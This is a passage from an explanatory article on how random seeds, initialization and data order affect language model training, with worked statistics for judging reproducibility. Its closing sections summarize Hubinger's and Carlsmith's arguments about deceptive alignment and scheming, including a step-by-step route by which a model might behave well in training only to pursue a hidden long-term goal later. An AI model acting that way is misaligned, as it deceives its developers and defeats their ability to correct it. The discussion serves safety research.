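| Initialization B | 57, 59 | 65, 67 | 62 |
| Mean | 57 | 63 | 60 |

The overall mean is 60. The two initializations average 2 points below and 2 points above it, so initialization contributes a variance of 2² = 4. The two data orders average 3 points below and 3 points above it, so data order contributes 3² = 9. Without an interaction, initialization A with data order 1 would average 60 − 2 − 3 = 55. It actually averages 56, and the other three combinations also differ from their expected values by 1 point, so the interaction contributes 1² = 1. The two runs of each combination each differ from their mean by 1 point, so the remaining variation contributes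 1² = 1.

These parts add up to 15, the variance of the eight scores. Data order accounts for 60% of it, initialization for 27%, and the interaction and the remainder for about 7% each. These shares describe only these eight runs. To estimate the typical effect of a new initialization, a team would need to test many more than two initializations and correct for the noise left in each average.

Some measures, such as KL divergence, compare two runs instead of scoring one. Researchers can then group pairs of runs by whether they share an initialization, a data order or neither. If runs with the same initialization differ as much as runs that share neither, the initialization did not affect that measure. The PolyPythias suite already allows this comparison at 160 million parameters. The original run and the six runs that change only the initialization or only the data order form 21 pairs, of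 which six share an initialization, six share a data order and nine share neither.

### Why changing both at once hides the source

An ordinary suite trains only the diagonal of such a table, with the first initialization on the first data order, the second on the second, and so on. In the example, those two combinations average 56 and 66. Initialization accounts for 4 points of the gap and data order for 6, but the two averages would be the same if initialization accounted for all 10. Adding more runs improves the estimate of the total variance but can't separate the two effects, because each run changes both the initialization and the data order.

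The two effects can also cancel. If the suite had paired initialization A with data order 2 and initialization B with data order 1, its averages would have been 60 and 58, and the team might have concluded that chance hardly matters.

Varying only one source is better, but the interaction still affects the result. Switching from initialization A to B raises the average by 2 points with data order 1 and by 6 points with data order 2, so the measured effect of initialization depends on which order the team held fixed. Averaged over both settings of the source held fixed, runs that vary only the initialization have a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and runs that vary only the data order have a variance of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. The sum is 17 instead of 15 because both figures include the interaction and the remainder.

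The label "data order" can cover more than the order of the texts. Van der Wal and colleagues prefer "batch composition" for the Pythia models, where the packing of texts into sequences also changes, so a difference in results between two of their data orders could come from either the order or the packing.

### What runs that vary one source have found

The oldest comparison, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on four tasks. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which assigns the labels. Data order and initialization caused comparable amounts of variation in performance. On a given dataset, some data orders and some initializations were consistently better than others, and some initializations did well on several tasks. But only the final layer started from random weights,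 so the result may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, compared the effects of initialization and data order by training 124-million-parameter models with the Llama design from scratch. For each pair of runs, they averaged the absolute difference in training loss over all steps after warm-up. The average over all pairs was 0.0111 when only the initialization changed and 0.0162 when only the data order changed. These differences are small, since a gap of 0.0111 in loss corresponds to about 1% in perplexity, but they are larger than the effect of some deliberate changes. When the team kept both seeds fixed and changed the learning-rate schedule, while adjusting the size of the weights to keep the ratio between learning rate and weight size the same, the loss moved by only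 0.0018 to 0.0026.

The comparison slightly overstates the effect of data order. Two runs with the same order compute their losses on the same batch at each step, whereas two runs with different orders use different batches, some of which are harder. Liu and colleagues removed much of this noise by smoothing the losses over roughly the last 100 steps. By a rough calculation, differences in batch difficulty could explain the whole gap between 0.0111 and 0.0162 only if they made a batch's average loss vary by about 0.15. With 128 sequences in each batch, that would take very large differences between individual sequences, so data order probably did have the larger effect.

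Nishida and colleagues reached a similar but weaker conclusion. They used the 160M PolyPythias runs to check which subjects dominate the texts that contribute most and least to a model's final weights. Runs with different initializations matched closely. Runs with different data orders followed the same broad course, but one of the three deviated somewhat in the texts that contributed least.

One run in three is weak evidence, and the measurement again treats initialization and data order differently. Nishida and colleagues sampled from the texts each model was training on at the time, so runs with different data orders were evaluated on different texts. The group that contributed least also contained only about 130 texts in each interval, although the team smoothed the results over ten intervals. The 160M models may not represent larger ones either, since science and technology became more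 common in this group late in training at 160M but less common at 410M.

The largest models in these comparisons have 1.3 billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* reports that when a new seed changed both the initialization and the data order, accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points on the last-word test LAMBADA and by 9 points on FDA, a test of retrieving information from documents. Much of this variation remained when only the initialization changed. If the spread was really the same in both sets of runs, the data order had little effect of its own, because the second set excludes only that part of the variance. But spreads estimated from a handful of runs are too rough to establish this, and the experiment had no matching runs that changed only the data order.

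The studies therefore don't agree on whether initialization or data order matters more. Their effects are about equal in fine-tuned BERT models, and data order matters somewhat more at 124 million and perhaps 160 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, initialization alone can shift benchmark scores by several points. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Training loss averages over a lot of text, while a benchmark score can depend on a few skills that some starting weights favour. In the 1.3B models, perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable even though several benchmark scores weren't. None of the three studies of training from scratch combined several initializations with several data orders, so the size of the interaction is unknown.

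### Branching a run partway through

Giving two runs different data orders from the first step shows whether data order matters, but not when. Kwok and colleagues describe a method from Frankle and colleagues that addresses the timing:

1. Train a model to step *k* and copy it.
2. Continue training both copies, each with its own data order.
3. At the end, check for a loss barrier between the copies by mixing their weights, as Juneja and colleagues did with fine-tuned models.

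If there is no clear barrier, both copies have ended in the same low-loss region. Repeating the experiment for different values of *k* shows when the choice of region stops depending on the data order. Frankle and colleagues found that this happens after an early period of instability.

Researchers could use the same method to find when the outcome of a developmental event is settled. Suppose a run acquires a skill at step 40,000. The team makes ten copies of it at step 5,000 and continues them with different data orders, and six acquire the skill. Ten copies made at step 20,000 all acquire it. The outcome was still open at step 5,000 but settled by step 20,000. The team also needs to copy a run that never acquires the skill, again at step 20,000. If those copies all fail, the two runs had already diverged by then. If they all succeed, the first run's copies may have all succeeded only because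 success is likely from almost any starting point at that stage.

With several parent runs, this becomes a decomposition of variance over time:

total variance = variance between the parents' averages + average variance among copies of the same parent

For copies made at step 0, the second part contains the full effect of data order, including its interaction with the starting weights. For copies made at the last step, it is zero. The outcome becomes fixed during the steps where the second part falls fastest.

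#### Testing sensitivity without later noise

In Frankle and colleagues' method, the copies keep receiving different batches until the end of training. If they separate, the cause could be the state of the model at step *k* or the accumulated effect of thousands of later differences. Kwok and colleagues removed the later differences by making one small change to one copy and then training both on identical batches, with every other random choice also fixed. The change was either random noise or the equivalent of one extra update on a random batch. Ordinary runs also have noise throughout training, so this method gives a lower bound on how far they would diverge.

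Sensitivity to tiny changes fades early in training, but networks that had become stable against ordinary training noise still diverged after a larger change. Whether an outcome is fixed therefore depends on the size of the disturbance, and a new data order is one kind of disturbance. Using a wider network, a shallower network or a longer warm-up reduced the sensitivity, but even combining them didn't remove it near the start of training.

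Kwok and colleagues also found no exponential growth during training, either in the distance between the two sets of weights or in the height of the loss barrier. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially, so the divergence isn't quite like the butterfly effect that the paper is named after.

The study's evidence from language models, BERT and OLMo, concerns fine-tuning. Pretrained networks in general were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, but additional pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable at the start of fine-tuning. Stability may therefore not increase steadily, so a team that wants to find when an outcome becomes fixed should branch training runs at several points rather than rely on one early test.

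The loss barrier is also only an indirect measure of skills. Two copies can have the same skill despite ending in different regions, or end in the same region and differ on a skill that hardly affects the loss. The regions did correspond roughly to different rules in McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models, but a team interested in a particular skill should test every copy for it as well as measure the barrier.

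### Does training erase the starting weights?

If the starting weights stopped mattering after enough training, differences between finished runs would have to come from data order or hardware. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested part of this idea with image classifiers. They multiplied the usual random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained ten seeds at each scale. They measured memory of the initialization as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

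The gap depended heavily on the training method. The table gives results for a nine-layer network trained on batches of 128 images. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, while Adam, a standard method for language models, adapts the update size for each weight.

| Training method | Gap between starting scales (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, low learning rate | 26.5 |
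| The same, learning rate 10 times higher | 23.8 |
| The same, learning rate 100 times higher | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 10 times higher, plus a pull on the weights towards zero | 0.3 |
| Adam, low learning rate | 4.3 |

With plain gradient descent at the low learning rate, the networks classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly at every scale, so a network can fit its training data and still be affected by its initialization. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference. A well-tuned training setup with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images eliminated the gap.

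Das and colleagues explain these results by measuring training time in units other than steps. For plain gradient descent, the relevant quantity is

T = (1 / b) × Σ η²,

where b is the batch size and η is the learning rate at each step. A learning rate ten times higher multiplies T by 100, while 5,000 passes instead of 300 multiply it by only about 17. Doubling the batch size for the same number of passes cuts T to a quarter, because there are half as many steps and each counts half as much. This fits the finding that larger batches slow forgetting. With the learning rate ten times higher, the gap was 9.7 points for batches of 16 but 23.8 for batches of 128.

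These results don't establish that initialization has no lasting effect on language models, even though those models are usually trained with optimizers like Adam. Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights, not the seed, and averaging over ten seeds hides the effect of any particular set of random values. Transformers can also be much more sensitive to scale than these image classifiers. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiments, a slightly larger scale in one layer changed which method the models learned.

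Research on identifying models suggests that some trace of the seed survives training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a transformer with random weights already prefers some tokens to others, and that the preferred tokens depend on the seed. The method finds these tokens by averaging the model's outputs over many inputs and picking out the tokens with unusually high averages. A statistical test then checks whether two models share these preferences. According to the paper, the preferences remain detectable at any later point in training, so a finished model can be matched to its starting weights. The paper calls them SeedPrints, and *DistDNA* (2026) cites a method of the same name by Tong, Wang and colleagues.

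A trace of the initialization can be reliable enough to identify a model without affecting its skills. A model might keep a slight bias toward certain tokens and still acquire every skill at the same step as models trained from other seeds. SeedPrints therefore don't contradict the image experiments, in which a good training recipe removed the effect of initialization scale on accuracy. They show that some trace of the initialization survives training, but they don't show that it influences any developmental event.

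Seeds can also leave detectable differences in what a model writes. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell which of several models had generated a text even when the models had trained on exactly the same data, and found that a different random seed could be enough to make the models distinguishable. This is easier than matching a finished model to its starting weights, because it can rely on any lasting difference between the models, including one caused by data order.

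## How many runs it takes to call an event reproducible

The public suites have five to 25 runs of each recipe, and many experiments have only three. An event that occurs in all the runs in a suite or experiment could still be missing from a sizeable share of runs with other seeds. A short calculation gives an upper bound on that share.

### Counting runs

Suppose an event occurs in a fraction p of all the runs that a recipe could produce. If the runs are independent, the probability that it occurs in all n observed runs is pⁿ. For p = 0.75 and ten runs, this is about 6%, so a true frequency of 75% is only just compatible with ten successes out of ten. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

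lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs observed, all with the event | Lower bound on the true frequency |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |

In all ten of the 160M PolyPythias runs, the model learned to complete a repeated string of numbers, which supports a frequency of at least 74%. Supporting a frequency of at least 95% would require 59 runs without a failure, and supporting 99% would require 299.

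One failure lowers the bound a lot. In the invented example near the start, nine of ten runs acquired long agreement. The lower bound is then 61%, the value of p at which nine or more successes in ten runs would have a 5% probability.

Pooling different recipes can make a result look more certain than it is. In the PolyPythias suite, 48 of the 50 runs passed through the states of the training map in order, which would give a lower bound of 88% if all 50 came from one recipe. But both exceptions were among the ten 410M runs, so the lower bound for that recipe is only 49%.

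The calculation also assumes that the researchers chose the event before looking at the results. If they track 40 events that each occur in 75% of runs, about two will occur in all ten runs by chance. A paper that reported only those two would make them look more reproducible than the other 38.

### Runs that end before the event

A count ignores when the event happened. Recording the step at which it happened gives more information, but a run that ends before the event has no such step. Statisticians call that run censored rather than missing, because researchers know the event had not happened by the last step they observed.

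Averaging only the successful runs discards this knowledge. Suppose all ten runs of recipe A acquire a skill, at step 50,000 on average. Only two of the ten runs of recipe B acquire it, at steps 10,000 and 20,000, and the other eight still lack it at step 100,000. The averages are 50,000 and 15,000, so B looks much faster even though it usually fails. Many of the smaller PolyPythias runs never passed the Mary-and-John test, so averaging only those that did could make small models look faster than they are.

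A survival curve uses every run. It estimates the fraction of runs that still lack the event at each step. It starts at 1, and whenever the event occurs, the researcher multiplies it by

1 − (runs in which the event occurs at this step) / (runs still training without it just before).

In this invented example, a team plans ten runs of 100,000 steps. Two of them run out of computing time at step 40,000.

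| Step | What happens | Runs still training without the skill just before | Estimated fraction without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One run acquires it | 10 | 0.90 |
| 20,000 | One run acquires it | 9 | 0.80 |
| 30,000 | One run acquires it | 8 | 0.70 |
| 40,000 | Two runs stop early | 7 | 0.70 |
| 50,000 | One run acquires it | 5 | 0.56 |
| 60,000 | One run acquires it | 4 | 0.42 |
| 80,000 | One run acquires it | 3 | 0.28 |
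| 100,000 | Training ends | 2 | 0.28 |

The estimated median is step 60,000, where the curve first drops below 0.5. The six successful runs acquired the skill at about step 42,000 on average. The curve implies that 72% of runs would have the skill by step 100,000, whereas counting the two stopped runs as failures would give 60%.

With ten runs, the late part of the curve is very uncertain. The usual formula gives the final 0.28 a standard error of about 0.16. We also can't tell from the curve whether a skill would appear at step 150,000 or never. The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to the skill. If the team had abandoned two runs because their loss was spiking, those runs might have been less likely to acquire the skill, and the 72% estimate would be too high.

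### Measuring agreement about order

The order of two events is easy to handle, because "A comes before B" is itself an event that each run either shows or doesn't. If A comes first in ten runs out of ten, the lower bound is again 74%. A censored run still counts if A occurred before the run ended and B did not, because A then came first.

With more than two events, researchers can use a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ, which compares two runs by checking every pair of events:

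τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the order is identical, and −1 means that it is reversed. Suppose three runs acquire four skills at these steps:

| Skill | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural endings | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Short agreement | 2,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Copying | 3,000 | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| Long agreement | 8,000 | 20,000 | not by the end |

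Four skills form six pairs. Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the order of short agreement and copying, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Runs 1 and 3 differ only in the order of plural endings and short agreement, which also gives 0.67. Runs 2 and 3 differ in the order of both pairs, which gives (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. The average is 0.56.

Three runs and four skills are too few to establish good agreement. The four skills can appear in 24 orders, so once the order in run 1 is fixed, the other two runs have 576 possible combinations. In 43 of these, or about 7%, the three runs agree at least as well as these did. Tracking more skills helps as much as training more runs. The GPT-2 comparison was much stronger on both counts, with 48 models and 64 grammar tests to rank.

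### Resampling both the runs and the test

Many claims about runs concern a score, such as how biased a model is, rather than an event that happens or doesn't. A score is uncertain because the team trained a limited number of models and also because the test has a limited number of items. Sellam and colleagues devised a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to handle both at once. It starts from a table with one column per seed and one row per test item:

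1. Draw as many seeds as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Separately, draw as many test items as the table has in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn seeds on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, and use the spread of the averages as the estimate of uncertainty.

The table has 18,000 answers, from 25 models on 720 sentences, but the 720 answers in each column share a seed and the 25 in each row share a sentence. Treating every answer as an independent observation would make the result look far too certain.

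When researchers compare two training methods, the procedure depends on how they made the models. In a paired design, each model in one group has a partner in the other that started from the same pretrained copy. The researchers then use the same drawn seeds for both groups, so the calculation takes account of any tendency of partners to score alike:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

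In an unpaired design, the two groups come from separate runs. The researchers draw seeds independently for each group but use the same test items for both.

#### The gender-bias case

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. They built these systems on the 25 MultiBERTs models and tested them on 720 sentences about 60 occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more readily a system linked it to pronouns of one gender than the other, then correlated these measurements with the share of men and women in each occupation in the United States. The further the correlation rises above 0, the more closely the system's errors follow occupational stereotypes.

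Accuracy hardly varied across seeds, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A test of a single model could have found almost no bias or a great deal of it, and the model's accuracy would not have shown that the result was unusual.

The team then trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. Afterwards the correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the original range. Comparing one untreated model with one treated model from a different seed could therefore have suggested that the treatment increased bias. The paired analysis avoids this by comparing each model with its own earlier version. The average correlation fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001, so about one of the 1,000 draws failed to show a reduction.

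The team also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, to see whether this reduced bias more than the extra 50,000 steps did. The new models had no partners, so this comparison was unpaired. The result depended on what the team resampled:

| What the team resampled | Estimated change in bias correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
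| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Resampling only the seeds treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest. The evidence that training from scratch helps is strong for those occupations but weak for occupations in general, because another 60 might give a different answer. The estimated change is nearly the same in all three rows, so the occupations must contribute more of the uncertainty than the seeds do. Even with unlimited runs, the p-value would remain near 0.05 if the estimate stayed the same, so the team would have gained more from adding occupations than from adding runs.

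#### Where resampling fails

The Multi-Bootstrap relies on having many seeds. On average, resampling three seeds underestimates the standard error due to seeds by about 18%. The underestimate falls to about 11% with five seeds and 2% with 25.

Resampling also can't produce an outcome that no observed run had. If all ten runs acquire a skill, every resampled set of ten contains only successes, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. In that case, the binomial bound of 74% should be used instead.

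### Differences that come from the test itself

Two equally good models can get different scores on a finite test. Suppose every run answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 20. The scores will average 90%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best of ten runs will typically score about 93%. That run would probably do no better than the others on 100 new questions of the same kind.

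In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan derives a way to remove this noise. Let n be the number of test items and εᵢ the share of runs that get item i wrong. Then

true variance ≈ n / (n − 1) × [observed variance − (1 / n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

The sum is the variance that the scores would have if a run's mistakes on different items were independent. In the example, it accounts for all of the observed variance, so the estimated true variance is zero. If some runs were better than others, a run that succeeded on one item would be more likely to succeed on others, and the variance of the scores would exceed the sum.

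Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning:

| Model | Observed standard deviation | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80% | 0.21% |
| BERT-Large | 2.24% | 2.08% |

Real differences between runs account for about 7% of the variance in scores for BERT-Base and 86% for BERT-Large. Picking the best of many BERT-Base runs would therefore be nearly useless. The 15% of BERT-Base runs that scored highest on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another. BERT-Large runs that did well on one set also tended to do well on the other.

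Real differences between runs can be larger on data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034% on ordinary photographs but 0.257% on sketches. Similarly, the fine-tuned BERT models scored alike on ordinary sentence pairs but very differently on pairs designed to expose a shortcut. Real differences can also be larger after less training. For another image classifier, the true standard deviation was 0.52% after four passes through the data and 0.033% after 64. Differences between runs at an early checkpoint may therefore be real even if they disappear later.

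### Benchmark scores across ten 7B runs

Madaan and colleagues measured how much scores varied between their ten 7B models. They compared this with the 95% confidence interval that a researcher could calculate from one model alone:

margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | 95% margin for one model (points) |
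|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | ±8.30 |
| ARC-C (science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | ±2.74 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | ±0.93 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | ±1.07 |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | ±0.72 |

They conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the confidence interval. But they compare one standard deviation across seeds with a margin of 1.96 standard errors. If the seed figures are also multiplied by 1.96, the variation between seeds is larger than the margin on five of their 14 benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model by training small added matrices and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the test's sampling variance.

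The margin describes how much a model's score might change with a new set of questions, while the variation between seeds describes how much it might change if the team trained the model again. A team comparing two training recipes on the same questions mainly needs to know the variation between seeds, and can use it to decide how many runs to train. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on ARC-C, it would need ten or eleven runs of each recipe. On HellaSwag, one run of each might be enough. These numbers are probably too low for ordinary training, because the ten runs used to estimate the variation all had the same data order.

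Some scores are also too erratic to date an event. Madaan and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how consistently scores rose across a run's 21 checkpoints. It averaged 0.99 for HellaSwag, so almost every checkpoint scored higher than the one before, but only 0.09 for MMLU. If researchers dated a skill to the first checkpoint that scored 27% on MMLU, the date would depend mostly on noise. When the models chose between the full text of the answers instead of the letters A to D, τ rose to 0.95, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points.

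Madaan and colleagues also recommend scoring models by the probability they give to an answer rather than by whether the answer is right. They divide the mean score by its standard deviation across seeds, and this ratio is higher for probabilities on every benchmark they compared. However, the mean score includes what a model would get by guessing, so the ratio is 52 on MMLU even though the models barely beat chance. If we first subtract the chance level from the mean, switching to probabilities raises the ratio from about 17 to 26 on ARC-C but lowers it from about 390 to 230 on HellaSwag. Using probabilities can therefore reduce the number of runs a comparison needs, but not on every benchmark.

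### Two experiments on formal languages

Some researchers train a model briefly on artificial sequences, such as correctly matched brackets, before training it on ordinary text. Based on one run, Hu and colleagues reported that this saved a 1B-parameter model 33% of its training tokens. Two studies from 2026 later repeated such experiments with several seeds.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on bracket sequences before ordinary text and measured how many fewer tokens they needed to match the loss of a model trained only on ordinary text. They tested six European languages, two tokenization methods and four kinds of bracket sequence. For their smallest models, with 154 million non-embedding parameters, they ran three seeds of each of the 48 combinations. Bracket training helped in all three runs for 20 combinations and hurt in all three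 for six. For the other 22, it helped in some runs and hurt in others, so a team that trained only one model could have reached either conclusion.

Some combinations would look consistent by chance. If each run were equally likely to gain or lose, all three runs would gain in about six of the 48 combinations (one in eight), and all three would lose in about another six. The 20 consistent gains are well above that, so the bracket training probably helps in some settings, although the 48 results aren't fully independent because several combinations share a baseline. The six consistent losses are no more than chance would produce.

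The best of the eight settings, which combined sequences of 128 kinds of nested bracket with the Llama 3 tokenizer, helped in all 18 runs across the six languages. If each run were an independent coin flip, the probability of a given setting helping in all 18 would be 1 in 262,144. Accounting for having picked the best of eight settings afterwards raises this to only about 1 in 33,000.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, but most of them have one run each. The seed test used 3B models trained on a single mixture of data, with three seeds for each method. The table shows how much the bracket training changed each result:

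| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general benchmarks (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| BLiMP grammar test (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Loss when repeating an earlier list of nouns (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

Three runs are enough for the general benchmarks, because the gain is large compared with its variation. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 1.5 to 2.1 points. For the grammar test it is about −1.3 to +1.8, so the bracket training could have helped, hurt or made no difference. Scores on this test also fluctuate within a run. In six of 12 combinations of model size and training data, the effect on grammar at the final checkpoint had the opposite sign to its average over the second half of training. This never happened on the general benchmarks.

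The paper attributes the general gains to better retrieval of earlier text, which the noun-list test measures. The seed test supports this explanation only weakly, because one run in three showed the opposite result. The 12 combinations give stronger evidence, because the loss on the noun lists fell in all of them. If one run in three normally showed no improvement, 12 improvements in a row would happen less than 1% of the time.

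## What repeated runs can show about what training selects for

Ten runs with different seeds can all develop the same property even if the training objective does not select for it. The objective is the quantity that training reduces, which for most language models is the loss on the next token. It selects for a property if models with that property have a lower loss than otherwise similar models without it.

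Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes an image classifier that learns to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When tested on the same forms with the colours swapped, it always classifies them by colour. Either colour or form would have given the right answer throughout training, so the loss can't explain this. Something else about the training process must make colour easier to learn.

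A property can recur across runs while making some predictions worse. Early in training, for example, Pythia models prefer the wrong answer, "John", to "Mary" in the Mary-and-John test. In the nine 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined, accuracy at the lowest point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. When they replaced the second "John" in the prompt with another name, the preference for the wrong answer weakened in all nine runs. The models were probably copying repeated words. Copying helps on a lot of ordinary text, so the training objective may select for it, with the mistake on this prompt as a side effect.

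### Causes that all the runs share

The runs in a suite usually have the same architecture, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and any of these could explain why they agree. If all ten runs develop a property, for example, the objective might favour it, or the architecture might. Both hypotheses predict the same result, so running more seeds won't help us choose between them. Researchers also have to vary the parts of the training setup that the runs share, such as the architecture.

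Michaelov and colleagues found the same early phases of training in three architectures, so the transformer design is unlikely to cause them. But all those models learned to predict the next word of ordinary text, so either that objective or the statistics of the text could be responsible.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses another possible cause, which is that training has to build a model in small steps. Evolution has the same constraint, which may be why animals don't have wheels (though wheels might also be a disadvantage in many natural environments). If small steps are the reason, evolution would fail to produce wheels however many times we replayed it, and we would be wrong to infer that wheels are useless.

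To test why a property is missing from a language model, researchers could add it, for example by training the model on special data, and then resume ordinary training. If the property survives and the loss is no higher than in other models, ordinary training probably had trouble producing it. If the property disappears, something in ordinary training works against it.

### Why variation doesn't show indifference

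When only some runs develop a property, it may have no effect on the objective, or the other runs may have failed to learn it even though it would have helped. For example, some of the smaller PolyPythias models never learned to complete a repeated string of numbers, although the objective was the same at every size. Model size may also explain why the predictions of the smallest models in Fehlauer and colleagues' study mostly didn't reconverge.

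Some runs may also be on a plateau when training ends. Others fail to train properly, and Nishida and colleagues treat the 410M run with seed 3 as one such failure. We can learn little from any of these cases about what the objective favours.

Comparing losses can help, but the average loss is often too coarse. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and reduces the loss on that token by 3 nats, it reduces the average loss by only 0.0003. In Liu and colleagues' small models, changing the initialization alone shifted the training loss by 0.0111 on average, about 37 times as much. Two runs could have the same overall loss even though the objective clearly favours one of them on the relevant tokens, so researchers need to compare the losses on those tokens.

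The table lists some common patterns, assuming there are enough runs to establish them.

| Result | What it supports | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Every run of one recipe has the property | The recipe reliably produces it | Change the architecture, data, optimizer and schedule one at a time, with several seeds each |
| Every run has it under many different recipes | The objective, or something common to all the data, favours it | Remove the property and see whether the loss rises; change the objective |
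| Every run has it for a while and then loses it | It belongs to an intermediate stage | Save more checkpoints and find out what replaces it |
| Some runs have it, and they have a lower loss on the relevant text | The objective favours it, but the other runs haven't reached it | Train the other runs for longer, or use a larger model |
| Some runs have it, and the losses on the relevant text are equal | The training data leave the choice open | Vary initialization and data order separately; add examples that separate the options |
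| No run has it | This recipe rarely or never produces it | Put the property into a model and resume training |

### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

AI safety researchers care about this because two models can behave equally well in training for different reasons. One might have the goals its developers intended. Another might behave well only so that training leaves it able to pursue some other goal later. Hubinger calls the second kind deceptively aligned, and Carlsmith calls such models schemers if they do this to gain power for themselves or other AI systems. If both kinds behave the same during training, the loss can't determine which one emerges.

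Path dependence is one way to think about what does determine it. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. They remain mostly agnostic about whether it is high or low, but the two cases have different consequences:

| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
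| Does a safety test halfway through training still apply at the end? | Probably | Later changes may invalidate it |
| Can an early intervention have a lasting effect? | Yes | Training is likely to undo it |
| Will two companies with slightly different recipes get similarly aligned models? | Perhaps not | Probably |
| Can a general rule, such as "the simplest solution wins", predict the result? | Not without following the steps of training | Possibly |

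Hubinger expects deceptive alignment by default in both cases, but for different reasons. If path dependence is high, he thinks the most likely route is this:

1. The model first learns rough goals that go along with good performance. In one experiment, a game-playing program learned to move to the right instead of seeking a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge.
2. The model learns how its training works and what its developers want.
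3. A small change to the weights turns one of the rough goals into a long-term goal. The model now does whatever its developers want, because it expects this to help it pursue that goal later.
4. Its performance no longer depends on what the goal is, so further training doesn't correct it.

Hubinger argues that training would favour this route because the third step is a simple change that brings a large improvement. The alternatives require many small corrections to the model's goals, each with a smaller benefit.

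If path dependence is low, the route training takes has little effect on the result, so only the finished models need comparing. Hubinger argues that a model with the intended goal has to store a full description of that goal, or of where to find it. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and infer what its developers want from its general knowledge. The deceptive model would therefore be simpler, though it would need extra computation to work out how to behave. Hubinger thinks simplicity will matter more than speed.

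Carlsmith disagrees about this comparison. His best guess is that training favours models that don't scheme, because scheming takes extra reasoning, so schemers would mostly arise when a model happens to acquire a suitable goal early and then gets stuck with it. He therefore considers scheming more likely if the outcome depends on the path training takes, and he guesses that it does. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence.

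### Does variation between seeds show that the path matters?

Hubinger cites two sets of results as evidence for high path dependence: McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models, and reinforcement learning experiments in which the same setup succeeds with some seeds and fails with others. He also cites work showing that researchers can make a method look better than it is by choosing among repeated runs. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which a model settles on an exact solution after a long period of poor results, and research by Mingard and colleagues on training as a form of random sampling.

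Carlsmith points out that the two sets of evidence don't necessarily conflict. He separates three questions: whether a new initialization would change the result, whether a slightly different training process would change it, and whether it matters that training builds the model step by step instead of jumping straight to a finished one. Seed studies answer the first question, but a new initialization can change the result even if the step-by-step construction makes no difference.

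The sampling theory shows why. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, studied how likely training is to produce a particular function, meaning a particular set of answers. They compared this with the result of drawing weights at random, over and over, until a network fits the training data. In that second procedure, the probability of ending with function *f* is

P(*f* given the data) = P(*f*) / Σ P(*g*),

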